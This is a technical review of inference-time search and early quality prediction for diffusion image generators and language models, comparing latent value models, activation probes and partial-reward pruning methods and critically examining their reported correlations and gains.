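*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* includes a search based on a modified form of FK steering. At certain steps, the search draws several next latents for each candidate instead of one and keeps the one StitchVM scores highest. StitchVM's diffusion layers are also the first layers of the next denoising step, so the search can reuse part of the scoring computation.

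The table gives GenEval scores with HPS v2 as the reward and four candidates.

| Generator | Single image | Best-of-N | FK steering | With StitchVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flux | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

StitchVM also gave the best GenEval score on all three generators when the reward was CLIP similarity or an aesthetic predictor, but its large gain on SD 3.5 Medium needs some caution. Choosing the best images by HPS v2 raised the HPS v2 score on that generator by only 0.002, compared with 0.015 on SD 3.5 Large. The candidates were flawed, perhaps because of the stochastic sampler that FK steering requires, so some of StitchVM's advantage on SD 3.5 Medium may come from correcting those flaws.

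The experiment also changes two things at once, because the version with StitchVM uses a different scoring method and scores more options. On Flux, eight candidates with six options each matched ordinary FK steering with 14 candidates, using a third less compute. This is useful to anyone who runs FK steering, but it doesn't show whether StitchVM's scores are more accurate than those from clean estimates. The options also branch from a single latent and probably share most of their layout, so choosing among them is a different task from choosing among seeds.

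*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* mentions one other latent scorer built for search, Lat-Search, which evaluates noisy latents so that the search doesn't have to finish every candidate. Lat-Search learns to convert the latent into an input for an existing reward model. The paper argues that these inputs still differ from the clean images the reward model was trained on, so recovering its original accuracy can take a lot of training. This criticism comes from a competitor, and the paper doesn't directly compare Lat-Search with its own method, StitchVM.

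The other models have less of a record in search. The next table includes NARF for comparison.

| Model | Input | Labels | Training cost | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARF | Decoded clean estimate | Final reward | 8 A100-hours | Pruning |
| SPM | Decoded clean estimate | Human choices | 116 A100-hours (SDXL) | Training generators; rank agreement on SDXL |
| LRM | Noisy latent | Filtered human choices | 52 A100-hours (SDXL) | Training generators |
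| DiNa-LRM | Noisy latent | Human choices | One epoch on eight GPUs | Judging finished images; training generators |
| StitchVM | Noisy latent | Score of the clean image | About 10 GH200-hours (512 pixels) | FK steering; guidance; training generators |

A reward model's success in training a generator is only weak evidence that it will work in search. Training averages over thousands of comparisons, so a reward model that is right 55% of the time can still improve the generator, but a search makes only a few decisions per prompt and can't undo them. The LRM preprint leaves a step-by-step version of best-of-N, which would have been a more relevant test, to future work.

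### Why learned scores get worse with noise

StitchVM's accuracy falls as the noise rises, partly because its training images differ from the generator's. *VaLoP* analyses this error. Let $p$ be the distribution of the generator's images and $q$ the distribution of the training images. A perfectly trained scorer returns $V^q(z_t)$, the average reward of the training images that could have produced the noisy latent $z_t$. The search would ideally use $V(z_t)$, the same average over the generator's images.

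At low noise the two hardly differ, because only one image fits the latent. At high noise many images fit, and the scorer fills in the gaps from the wrong collection. To make this precise, compare what $p$ and $q$ imply about the clean image behind the same latent, and let $\Delta_t$ be the average difference, measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Since the noise is the same in both cases, the total divergence between $p$ and $q$ splits into two parts:

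$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) + \Delta_t,$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distributions after noising. Adding noise makes the two collections look more alike, so the first part shrinks and $\Delta_t$ has to grow. It rises from 0 for clean images to the full divergence at pure noise. If the reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|V^q(z_t) - V(z_t)\big| \le B\sqrt{2\Delta_t}.$$

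This upper limit on the error is loose. Two numbers between $-B$ and $B$ can't differ by more than $2B$, so the limit is uninformative once $\Delta_t$ reaches 2, which probably happens quite early for large images. An error in the value also doesn't always affect the ranking. At pure noise, $V^q$ and $V$ are both constant for a given prompt, and adding a constant to every candidate's score doesn't change their ranking. Pruning is at risk at intermediate noise levels, where the error can differ between candidates.

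*VaLoP* studies guidance, which changes a single image during generation instead of choosing among several. Guidance moves the latent in the direction that raises the predicted reward fastest. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a single such move raised HPS v2 less than half as much at high noise as at low noise, both with StitchVM and with the older method of differentiating the reward of the clean estimate. This result fits the theory, but early moves could also be less effective for other reasons, such as later steps partly undoing them.

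*VaLoP* addresses this with a lookahead that takes one deterministic step from noise level $t$ to about $0.6t$, evaluates StitchVM there, and works out how the current latent should change. With HPS v2 as the goal, this raised the final HPS v2 score from 0.366 to 0.382 on SD 3.5 Medium. It also raised GenEval from 0.694 to 0.726, whereas guidance with plain StitchVM lowered GenEval to 0.647 while raising HPS v2, a clear case of reward hacking.

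A seed search could use a simpler form of the lookahead, since it needs only the score at the less noisy latent, not the direction of improvement. This would require one extra pass through StitchVM's early layers for each candidate. But the single step is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the step gets longer. In *VaLoP*'s tests, jumping all the way to the clean estimate was worse than stopping partway.

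### Noised images or the generator's own runs

Training on the generator's own images removes the mismatch between $p$ and $q$, but it doesn't fully solve the problem for a seed search. If the latents come from adding noise to those images, the network still learns an average over possible final images, even though a deterministic sampler turns each latent into only one.

In the earlier example with two images, the average still ranks latents correctly. If +1 is the better image, every latent on the way to +1 gets a higher average than every latent on the way to −1. With a third image, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose −1, 0 and +1 are equally common and have rewards of 0, 1 and 0.9. Deterministic paths can't cross, so the lowest third of latents end at −1, the middle third at 0 and the highest third at +1. At noise level 0.9, the boundaries between these thirds are at about −0.39 and 0.39.

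| Latent | Final image | Final reward | Average learned from noised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

A perfectly trained network puts these two candidates in the wrong order. The latent of 1.0 gets the higher average because it is less likely to be a noised version of −1, the bad image. That is irrelevant, since neither latent will end at −1. The averages are also very close, so even a small prediction error could reorder other pairs.

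With recorded deterministic runs, as in NARF, the ideal predictions would be the actual rewards, 1.0 and 0.9. Yu and colleagues chose such runs because the runs match what the reward model will see during a search. They don't discuss the fixed ending.

If the sampler is stochastic and the generator is exact, both kinds of data have the same ideal prediction, as *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* also notes. So StitchVM's training data suit FK steering reasonably well, apart from the mismatch that *VaLoP* describes. For seed search with a deterministic sampler, recorded runs are better in principle.

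In practice the advantage could be small at high noise. The boundaries between endings are simple with three images on a line, but they are presumably very intricate for real latents, and a network that can't learn them will predict something close to the average. Recorded runs also take a lot of compute, because each one requires a full generation and yields a single ending, while an existing image can be noised repeatedly with almost no compute. The runs may also become outdated, because changing the guidance scale or the number of steps changes where a seed ends.

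SPM's lead over NARF at noisy steps is consistent with this, since SPM was trained on a great many noised images and NARF on a smaller number of recorded runs. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the two models were also trained on different labels. Both also scored decoded estimates, which may hide differences between latents that a model could learn from recorded runs.

The two approaches are easy to combine. Yu and colleagues write that latent scoring would need a different architecture from theirs, and StitchVM provides one. StitchVM's loss already has the right form for training on both kinds of data, so one could train it on noised images, then fine-tune it on recorded runs with each run's final reward as the target. For seed search, this combination looks like the most promising way to build a latent scorer, but there is no evidence yet that it would rank seeds better than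 NARF.

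## Can the generator's internal activations forecast final quality?

At every denoising step, the generator passes the noisy latent through dozens of layers, and each layer produces an array of numbers called activations. A search normally doesn't use them, but a small network called a probe can predict the finished image's score from them. The search then doesn't need to decode the latent or have a reward model judge an unfinished image. Some latent reward models also use a diffusion model's layers, but they mostly learn to recognise a finished image behind added noise. A probe learns from the generator's own runs, as Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned reward model (NARF) does.

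### Probe-Select

Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, noticed that some layers show stable outlines of objects while the latent still looks like noise. Their method, Probe-Select, reads one such layer, such as block 28 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It shrinks the activations to a 48-by-48 grid and compresses them to 48 numbers per position. A small network combines these numbers with the noise level and, for scores that depend on the prompt, an encoding of the prompt.

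The training images come from 100,000 captions in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. Each generator makes five images per caption. Eight evaluators score the finished images, and each evaluator gets its own probe. The main loss compares images within a training batch of size $B$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\hat{y}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j:\,y_j+\alpha<y_i}\exp(\hat{y}_j/\tau)}.$$

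Here $y_i$ is the final score of image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences. The loss falls when an image's forecast rises above those of images with clearly lower final scores. The margin $\alpha$, which excludes near-ties, starts at 0.4 standard deviations and shrinks during training. Starting it at 0.01 instead lowered the rank correlation for ImageReward from 0.99 to 0.90. A second loss pulls the probe's internal representation of an image towards the encoding of its prompt and away from those of other prompts.

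The table gives Spearman's rho between the final score and the forecast made after 20% of the steps, for six of the eight evaluators. BLIP-ITM estimates whether a caption matches an image.

| Final score | SD 2 | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3.5 Large | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| BLIP-ITM | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PickScore | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
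| HPS v2.1 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The median over all eight evaluators is at least 0.7 on every generator. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, rho for ImageReward rises from 0.29 after 5% of the steps to 0.78 after 10% and 0.99 after 20%, then stays there.

#### Do these correlations show that the probe can rank seeds?

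Guo and colleagues don't say whether they computed rho separately for each caption or pooled all the images. If they pooled them, the probe could get a high rho just by predicting which captions are easy. Suppose ImageReward scores have a standard deviation of 1 over all images and 0.47 within a caption, which is about what Yu and colleagues report for Flux. A probe that predicted every caption's average score exactly, but couldn't tell seeds apart, would reach a correlation of $\sqrt{1-0.47^2}$, or 0.88. The balance of variation within and between captions differs between evaluators, but a probe with no ability to rank seeds could reach most of the values in the table.

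There are some signs of pooling across prompts. The second loss only makes sense if a batch contains many different prompts, so training mostly compares images for different captions. Without that loss, rho for ImageReward on Flux drops from 0.99 to 0.66. Rho also hardly changes between 20% and 60% of the steps, although a forecast for individual seeds should improve as detail appears. However, a probe that relied on the text alone should do better than the observed rho of 0.29 after 5% of the steps, because the text is available from the start.

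A rho of 0.99 would be remarkable either way. With five seeds, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers rho from 1 to 0.9, so an average of 0.99 within captions would require perfect rankings for at least nine captions in ten. In the TTSnap measurements on Flux, ImageReward's ranking of clean estimates was less accurate than that even after step 15 of 20.

#### What the selected images show

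Selection is a better test because it compares seeds for the same caption. Guo and colleagues ran five seeds for 20% of the steps and finished only the one with the highest forecast. Compared with no selection, this raised the average ImageReward score from 0.92 to 1.79 on Flux and from 0.49 to 1.59 on Stable Diffusion 2.

These gains don't fit with another experiment in the same paper. On Flux with 1,000 MS-COCO captions, the seed with the best forecast out of 10 averaged about 1.36, and the best out of 100 about 1.45, compared with 0.95 without selection. Choosing from five seeds shouldn't give a much better result than choosing from 100. The first experiment may have kept the top fifth of all images, which would favour easy captions and could explain the difference, but the paper describes a choice for each caption. On four other prompt sets, the gains were between 0.26 and 0.47, closer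 to those in the second experiment.

The second experiment is still good evidence that the probe can rank seeds. Under the normal model, choosing one of ten seeds by a forecast gains $1.54\rho$ standard deviations, where $\rho$ is the correlation within a prompt. A gain of 0.41 then implies a $\rho$ of 0.57 if the standard deviation is 0.47, or 0.92 if it is 0.29, the rough value from the DOG-Trim results. The TTSnap figures convert to a $\rho$ of 0.26 for the original ImageReward and 0.50 for NARF after 20% of the steps on Flux. Probe-Select could be slightly or much better than NARF, but nobody seems to have compared them on the same seeds.

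The paper's headline saving of 64% is relative to finishing all five seeds. Running five seeds for 20% of the steps and finishing one takes $0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36$ of that denoising. But the quality baseline is the average of the five images, which is what a user would expect from a single run, and Probe-Select takes 80% more denoising than a single run. A natural comparison is best-of-2, which takes 2 full runs instead of 1.8 and gains 0.56 standard deviations. To match that gain, Probe-Select needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.49 between predicted and final quality. It probably achieves this, but the paper doesn't include the comparison.

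### Diffusion Probe

*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of activation, the attention weights that determine how strongly each part of an image draws on each word of the prompt as the generator denoises the image. These weights form a map for every word. In the paper's examples, an object's map is concentrated in one place early on if the finished image shows the object correctly, and diffuse if the object is missing.

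The probe is a small convolutional network that predicts the final ImageReward score from the noise level and the maps from ten layers. Its loss is squared error, as in NARF. Cui and colleagues trained it on 15,000 MS-COCO prompts and tested it on 5,000 others, with 25 denoising steps. The table gives Spearman's rho.

| After step (of 25) | SDXL | Flux | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
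| 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Accuracy peaks around step 10, but Cui and colleagues use step 5 in their applications because it saves more computation.

These correlations are pooled. The supplement describes a single correlation between all the forecasts and all the final scores. It also says the researchers picked test images to cover a wide range of quality, which raises the correlation further. The figures therefore don't show that the probe can rank seeds. Even the values after the first step look high, given that ImageReward's within-prompt ranking on Flux is still random at that point, and they may be unreliable. On SDXL, the probe separates the better half of images from the worse half with an AUC (the chance of correctly ranking a random pair with one image from each half) of only 0.53, while a rho of 0.49 would normally go with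 about 0.73.

The selection results suggest that the probe ranks seeds poorly. When it chose one of ten seeds after step 5, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 on SDXL and from 1.02 to 1.06 on Flux. The Flux gain is a tenth of what Probe-Select achieved, also with ten seeds, on MS-COCO captions and after a fifth of the steps. Under the normal model, the Flux gain implies a within-prompt correlation below 0.1, although the pooled correlation is 0.76.

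The search took 42.6 seconds, compared with 147 to finish all ten images. About three images could be finished in that time, and picking the best of three would gain roughly 0.25 on Flux, even with the lower standard deviation of 0.29. On this evidence, finishing three seeds and scoring them normally is better than running the search.

A pooled correlation is more relevant to deciding which prompts need rewriting. Cui and colleagues also use the probe to flag weak prompts, which a language model rewrites, and then to choose among the new versions. On Flux, this raised the average ImageReward score from 1.02 to 1.10, twice the gain from choosing seeds. On SDXL, it made almost no difference.

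### Are attention maps a good basis for ranking seeds?

Two other methods based on attention maps suggest the same weakness. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (Zhang, Liu and Hong, 2026) ranks seeds without any training. Its method, ABSS, measures the image's attention to the prompt's main nouns after 10 of 50 steps, then finishes the top three of ten seeds.

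This ranking compares candidates for the same prompt, and its overlap with the ranking by final HPS score is 0.68. How good that is depends on the share of candidates being compared, since chance would give 0.5 for the top half and 0.3 for the top three of ten. The paper also reports an NDCG above 0.9, a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking. But NDCG can be close to 1 even for a random order if the candidates' scores are similar, as HPS scores usually are.

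ABSS helps on older generators. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised the average ImageReward score on one prompt set from 0.06 to 0.20. On Flux, it gained only 0.01 to 0.06 on three prompt sets. Perfectly choosing the best three of ten seeds would gain about 0.5, given a standard deviation of 0.47 in the scores. On Hunyuan-DiT, another recent generator, the largest gain was 0.005.

In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) directly compared attention maps with the clean estimate. Their network, HEaD+, predicts whether each object in the prompt will appear in the finished image, and the search restarts with a new seed if it predicts that one will be missing. An object detector supplied the training labels. The table gives the results halfway through 50 steps.

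| Input | Missing objects caught | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Text and attention maps | 62.4% | 93.8% |
| Text and clean estimate | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| All three | 77.0% | 93.4% |

The clean estimate is more useful than the attention maps, and adding the maps to it helps only a little. These figures pool all prompts, so they don't measure seed ranking either, but they do compare the inputs on the same task.

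HEaD+ also shows that an inaccurate early forecast can save more time than an accurate late one. A forecast after step 5 catches only half of the missing objects, but in simulations it cuts the time needed to get a complete image by 38%. A forecast after step 25 cuts that time by 14%.

### Probes compared with rescoring the clean estimate

#### Cost per check

A Diffusion Probe forecast takes 0.05 seconds and negligible arithmetic, but rescoring also takes little compute on Flux. According to Yu and colleagues' figures, decoding and scoring a candidate after step 5 of 20 adds only about 3% to the compute already spent on it. On SDXL, which has a heavier decoder, it adds about 17%. Any advantage of a probe over rescoring therefore has to come mainly from accuracy.

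Skipping the decoder matters more when generation is very fast. Bucciarelli and colleagues pass the hidden states of a one-step generator to a language model, which judges the image without decoding it. At equal running time, this beat a verifier that uses the decoded image by 3.1 percentage points on GenEval with best-of-2, but by only 0.5 with best-of-6. Their method judges a completed generation, though, so it doesn't need to forecast final quality.

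Guo and colleagues report that after 20% of the steps, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the final score, compared with about 0.52 for BLIP-ITM scores of the decoded clean estimate. But the probe was trained to forecast the final score, while BLIP-ITM was used without fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would be with an evaluator fine-tuned on clean estimates, as in NARF.

#### Access to the generator

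A probe needs activations from particular layers, while rescoring needs only the noisy latent, the network's ordinary output and the decoder, all of which most image-generation software already exposes. Attention maps are the hardest input to get, because fast implementations of attention don't store them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed systems may not provide them. Neither approach is possible with a service that returns only finished images.

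#### Retraining for a new generator

Guimarães and Perona's pruning works with a new generator immediately because it uses an unmodified reward model. In its main experiments, Probe-Select trains a new set of probes for each generator, using 500,000 images, compared with 20,000 to 40,000 for NARF. On the code page for *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the researchers describe the data preparation as expensive and time-consuming.

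Probes may not always need retraining for a new generator. When Guo and colleagues moved probes between generators, rho stayed between 0.86 and 0.98. This is surprising because different networks have no obvious reason to encode an image in the same way. It would be easier to explain if much of the forecast came from the prompt, so a within-prompt test is especially important. Diffusion Probe also transfers to some extent, with a probe trained on Flux reaching a pooled rho of 0.70 on SDXL.

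#### Dependence on the evaluator

Like NARF, a probe reproduces the mistakes of the evaluator that labelled its training images. Changing the evaluator means training another probe, though the stored activations can be reused. In the supplement to *Diffusion Probe*, probes on Flux reached a rho of 0.74 when trained on aesthetic scores and 0.77 when trained on CLIP similarity, close to the 0.76 for ImageReward. With rescoring, a search can switch to a better evaluator without training. Fan and colleagues did this with a multimodal model, which judged object positions better from clean estimates at step 8 of 40 than ImageReward did from finished images.

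## How reliable are reward models on half-written text?

The candidates in a text search are answers that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and repeats this until it draws the token that marks the end. An unfinished candidate is a prefix, the first part of an answer.

Most text reward models are trained like ImageReward, with the same pairwise loss, on annotators' choices between two complete answers to the same prompt. To score a prefix, a search algorithm gives the reward model the prompt and the text so far, as if the answer ended there.

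### A prefix compared with a clean estimate

Every token in a prefix will appear in the finished answer, so the reward model scores ordinary text. This avoids the error that comes from scoring a clean estimate, which can average several images into a blend that the generator will never produce. But the text that decides the final reward may still be missing. For example, two solutions to a maths problem can be equally good for ten lines before one makes a mistake in the eleventh.

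A language model usually samples the rest of an answer at random, as a stochastic image sampler does with its remaining steps, and this limits how well any early score can predict the final reward. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) models the final reward as a sum of independent random amounts with equal variance, one for each of the answer's $L$ tokens. The sum after $\tau$ tokens then has a correlation of $\sqrt{\tau/L}$ with the total. No other early score can do better in this model, because the tokens written so far carry no information about the rest. The highest possible correlation is therefore 0.50 after a quarter of the answer and 0.87 after three quarters.

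Real answers are probably more predictable than this, since an opening often determines what follows. A search could also remove the randomness by sampling only the opening and always choosing the most probable token after that. Each opening would then have only one ending, though not necessarily a good one.

### Why training on complete answers isn't enough

The training loss depends only on the scores of complete answers, so training doesn't directly constrain the scores of prefixes (unfinished answers). In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) state as a theorem that a reward model can minimise this loss and still give a prefix any score.

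Their example is a reward model that gives every prefix a score of 0 and every complete answer its proper score. Its training loss is as low as possible. Now suppose a search uses it to choose each next token $y_i$ of the answer to a prompt $x$, by adding a multiple of the reward $r$ to the language model's own log-probability:

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \beta\, r(x, y_{\le i}).$$

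This reward model gives every option the same reward until the last token, so the reward can affect only that token. A search that used the model to prune any earlier would choose at random.

The theorem shows that training allows reward models to be this bad, but real ones are unlikely to be. A network applies what it learned from complete answers to whatever text it receives, and a prefix that stops at the end of a sentence can look just like a short complete answer. Measurements of how well this works have given conflicting results.

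### Speculative Rejection

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses unmodified reward models to prune unfinished generations. Its method takes advantage of a GPU's ability to hold many more short prefixes than complete answers, since a language model needs memory for every token it has written.

1. Start as many answers as the GPU can hold, for instance 5,000.
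2. Write until memory is almost full.
3. Score all the prefixes and drop a fixed fraction with the lowest scores.
4. Continue with the rest, pruning again whenever memory runs short, and return the finished answer with the highest score.

In the Speculative Rejection experiments, one GPU could hold 120 complete answers. With Llama-3-8B as the language model and a reward model based on Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs, or 1,920 to 3,840 complete answers, to match in about the same time. The reduction in GPUs looks larger than the improvement in reward because best-of-N is very inefficient at this scale. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 1,920 answers is only about 0.85 standard deviations better than the best of 120, and the best of 3,840 is about 1.04 better. The method helped less with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose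 shorter answers leave fewer chances to prune.

Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the selected answers with those from best-of-120. The table shows how often it preferred each method's answer.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-3840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative Rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

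The Llama-3-8B result is suspiciously good. Pruning can only return an answer from its starting pool, and the best of about 5,000 answers should be barely better than the best of 3,840. The two methods ran on different software, so something other than pruning may have changed the answers. On Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection falls between best-of-960 and best-of-1920, which is easier to believe and still a large saving.

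#### The evidence on correlation

The method relies on a positive correlation between partial and final rewards. For one prompt, a request for help stealing from a bank account, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. An answer that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 at 256 tokens and 8.19 when complete. One that began to explain what hackers do scored −1.88 and −0.50. Stopping every answer that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept the answer that eventually scored best and saved about 85% of the tokens, although the right threshold can't be known in advance during a search.

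The paper also plots Pearson and Kendall correlations between partial and final rewards for answers to 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. It reports that the correlations are positive within a prompt but gives no average values in its text. It warns that the correlations, and therefore the best fraction to drop, probably vary from prompt to prompt.

### The case against partial scores

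*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu et al., 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion and calls the scores of partial answers "chaotic". Part of the evidence is how an answer's score changes from sentence to sentence. In one answer explaining variance, the score drops by 6.13 when the text introduces a formula, rises by 0.56 with the formula itself, and rises by another 4.12 when the answer starts to define the symbols.

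These swings can distort comparisons between candidates because answers reach their formulas at different points. A checkpoint after a fixed number of tokens therefore scores some answers during a dip. The example shows how a search could drop a good answer, but not how often this happens.

Qiu and colleagues also plot early scores against final rewards for answers of up to 192 tokens, using prefixes one third as long as the answer. They find "barely any correlation", but the plot covers only one prompt, so the result may not be typical.

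The search method TreeBoN writes the first quarter of each of 128 answers, keeps the best 32 prefixes, and continues each in four ways. It repeats the selection and continuation until the answers are complete, then returns the one with the highest final reward. When an ordinary reward model scored the prefixes, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's answer to the best-of-128 answer in only 50.5% to 53.0% of cases, depending on the maximum length.

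This is a poor result, but it suggests that the partial scores carried some information. The tree's final answers share openings, so they are less varied than 128 independent answers. If the tree had chosen prefixes at random, it should have done worse than best-of-128.

Qiu and colleagues also compared a simple version of Speculative Rejection with best-of-16. GPT-4 preferred the Speculative Rejection answers 49.7% of the time at a maximum length of 192 tokens and 48.8% at 384. This test could hardly have detected a benefit. The pruned search started 19 answers and dropped 30% of them, which takes the same number of tokens as 16 complete answers. Even with perfect pruning, the best of 19 answers would have a higher reward than the best of 16 others only 54% of the time (19/35). With random pruning, the figure would be about 45%. The standard error is 2.9 points, and GPT-4 doesn't always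 agree with the reward model, so the results are consistent with the reward model having almost any level of accuracy on unfinished answers.

### Agreement from block to block

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports actual reward model scores. Llama-3.1-8B responded to 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour, writing up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. A small reward model based on DeBERTa scored the text. Quamar and colleagues describe it as a process reward model, the kind that judges reasoning step by step, but it is a general model trained on human preferences.

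| Tokens written | Share of maximum | Pearson | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 29% |
| 96 | 75% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 8% |

The correlation of 0.97 therefore applies to answers that are at least three quarters complete, when little computation is left to save. Some answers may have ended before 96 tokens, in which case the two scores are identical. Others may have hit the limit of 128 tokens, so even their "final" reward is for unfinished text. The paper doesn't state whether it computed the correlations within each prompt.

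The first block is more relevant to pruning, and its tau of 0.42 is respectable. For ImageReward on Flux, tau was 0.27 a quarter of the way through generation and 0.81 three quarters of the way through. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but these results don't suggest that early scores are less reliable for text than for images.

The Pearson correlation after the first block is close to the token-sum model's maximum of 0.50, but the correlation after the third is well above the maximum of 0.87, probably because early tokens matter more than later ones. Quamar and colleagues found that the variance of the scores among candidate blocks fell by nearly half from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. If the variances of the blocks' contributions to the reward fell in the same proportions, the maximum after three blocks would be about 0.94.

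The search generates several versions of each block, keeps the highest-scoring one, and moves on to the next. With the same total number of tokens, it can divide its attempts evenly over the four blocks or concentrate them at the beginning or the end. The table gives the share of HH-RLHF comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the search's answer to the language model's ordinary answer, averaged over eight language models.

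| Search | Preferred |
|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 70% |
| Most attempts on late blocks | 73% |
| Equal attempts | 75% |
| Most attempts on early blocks | 77% |

The search does best when it makes most of its choices early, when the scores are least reliable, because the options differ most then. All three blockwise searches beat best-of-30 on average with the same number of attempts. The lead is small, but it would be hard to explain if early scores were mostly noise.

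#### Reconciling the three studies

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Prompts | Prefix | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 100, general instructions | Several lengths | Positive |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1, general instruction | A third of up to 192 tokens | Barely any |
| Quamar and colleagues | 50, helpfulness and harmlessness | 32 to 96 of up to 128 tokens | 0.51 rising to 0.97 |

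How closely a reward model's scores on partial and finished responses agree probably depends a lot on the kind of prompt. When someone asks how to hack a bank account, the first sentence of the response usually shows whether it will refuse, which largely determines its harmlessness score. But an explanation of variance can start well and still get the formula wrong. Early agreement should be high for prompts like the first, which are common in HH-RLHF.

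The reward models differ too. Rashid and colleagues proved that two reward models that agree perfectly on complete answers can disagree about every prefix, so one model's correlation doesn't carry over to another. Prefix length accounts for some of the remaining difference, since a third of 192 tokens is 64, while the single-prompt example from Sun and colleagues uses 256 tokens.

The correlation between partial and final scores can be positive on average and still be close to zero for one prompt. On this evidence, partial scores are usually informative, but how informative depends on the reward model and the kind of prompt, so anyone who wants to prune should measure the correlation for their own reward model and prompts. This takes no training. It is enough to generate a few dozen complete answers for each of about a hundred typical prompts, score each answer at several lengths, and compute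 the correlation within each prompt.

### Scoring at sentence boundaries

A simple remedy is to wait for a natural break before scoring, so that the prefix looks more like the complete answers in the training data. Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS), another search method, uses the language model's uncertainty to find these breaks. The next token is often easy to guess inside a phrase, but many tokens are possible at the start of a new idea, so high uncertainty suggests a break.

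When Qiu and colleagues tried stopping at a break on their one prompt, the correlation rose slightly but remained very weak. In their comparison at equal token counts, CARDS did about as well as best-of-16: GPT-4 preferred CARDS's answers 51.0% and 49.7% of the time at the two lengths. Quamar and colleagues found that fixed-length blocks were sufficient for their purposes. There is little evidence so far that the stopping point matters much for ordinary answers, and waiting for a break means comparing prefixes of different lengths, which can introduce bias.

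### A value function from two language models

TreeBoN's own remedy replaces the reward model during the search. It uses a language model that other researchers fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on human or automated preferences without a separate reward model. Write $\pi^*$ for the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before tuning. If the tuning worked perfectly, the log-ratio of the two probabilities for a token is proportional to the change in value that the token brings. Over a prefix of $K$ tokens the changes add up:

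$$\beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})} = V(x, y_{\le K}) - V(x).$$

Here $V$ is the soft value function, which gives extra weight to good endings, and $\beta$ is a constant from the tuning. The last term is the same for every candidate, so ranking prefixes by this sum ranks them by value.

The division by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is essential. When Qiu and colleagues scored prefixes by the tuned model's probabilities alone, GPT-4 preferred the results to those of best-of-128 only 22% of the time, compared with 62% for the log-ratio. Probable text can be dull or repetitive, whereas the ratio measures how much preference training raised each token's probability. TreeBoN also gives earlier tokens more weight. The score then no longer corresponds exactly to the value function, but the weighting hardly changes the win rate (62.1% with it and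 61.5% without).

The next table compares several searches against best-of-128 on AlpacaFarm. The method in the last row builds no tree and uses the weighted log-ratio to pick one of 128 complete answers.

| Maximum tokens | 192 | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Tree with log-ratio | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |
| No tree, log-ratio picks | 58.5% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 53.2% |

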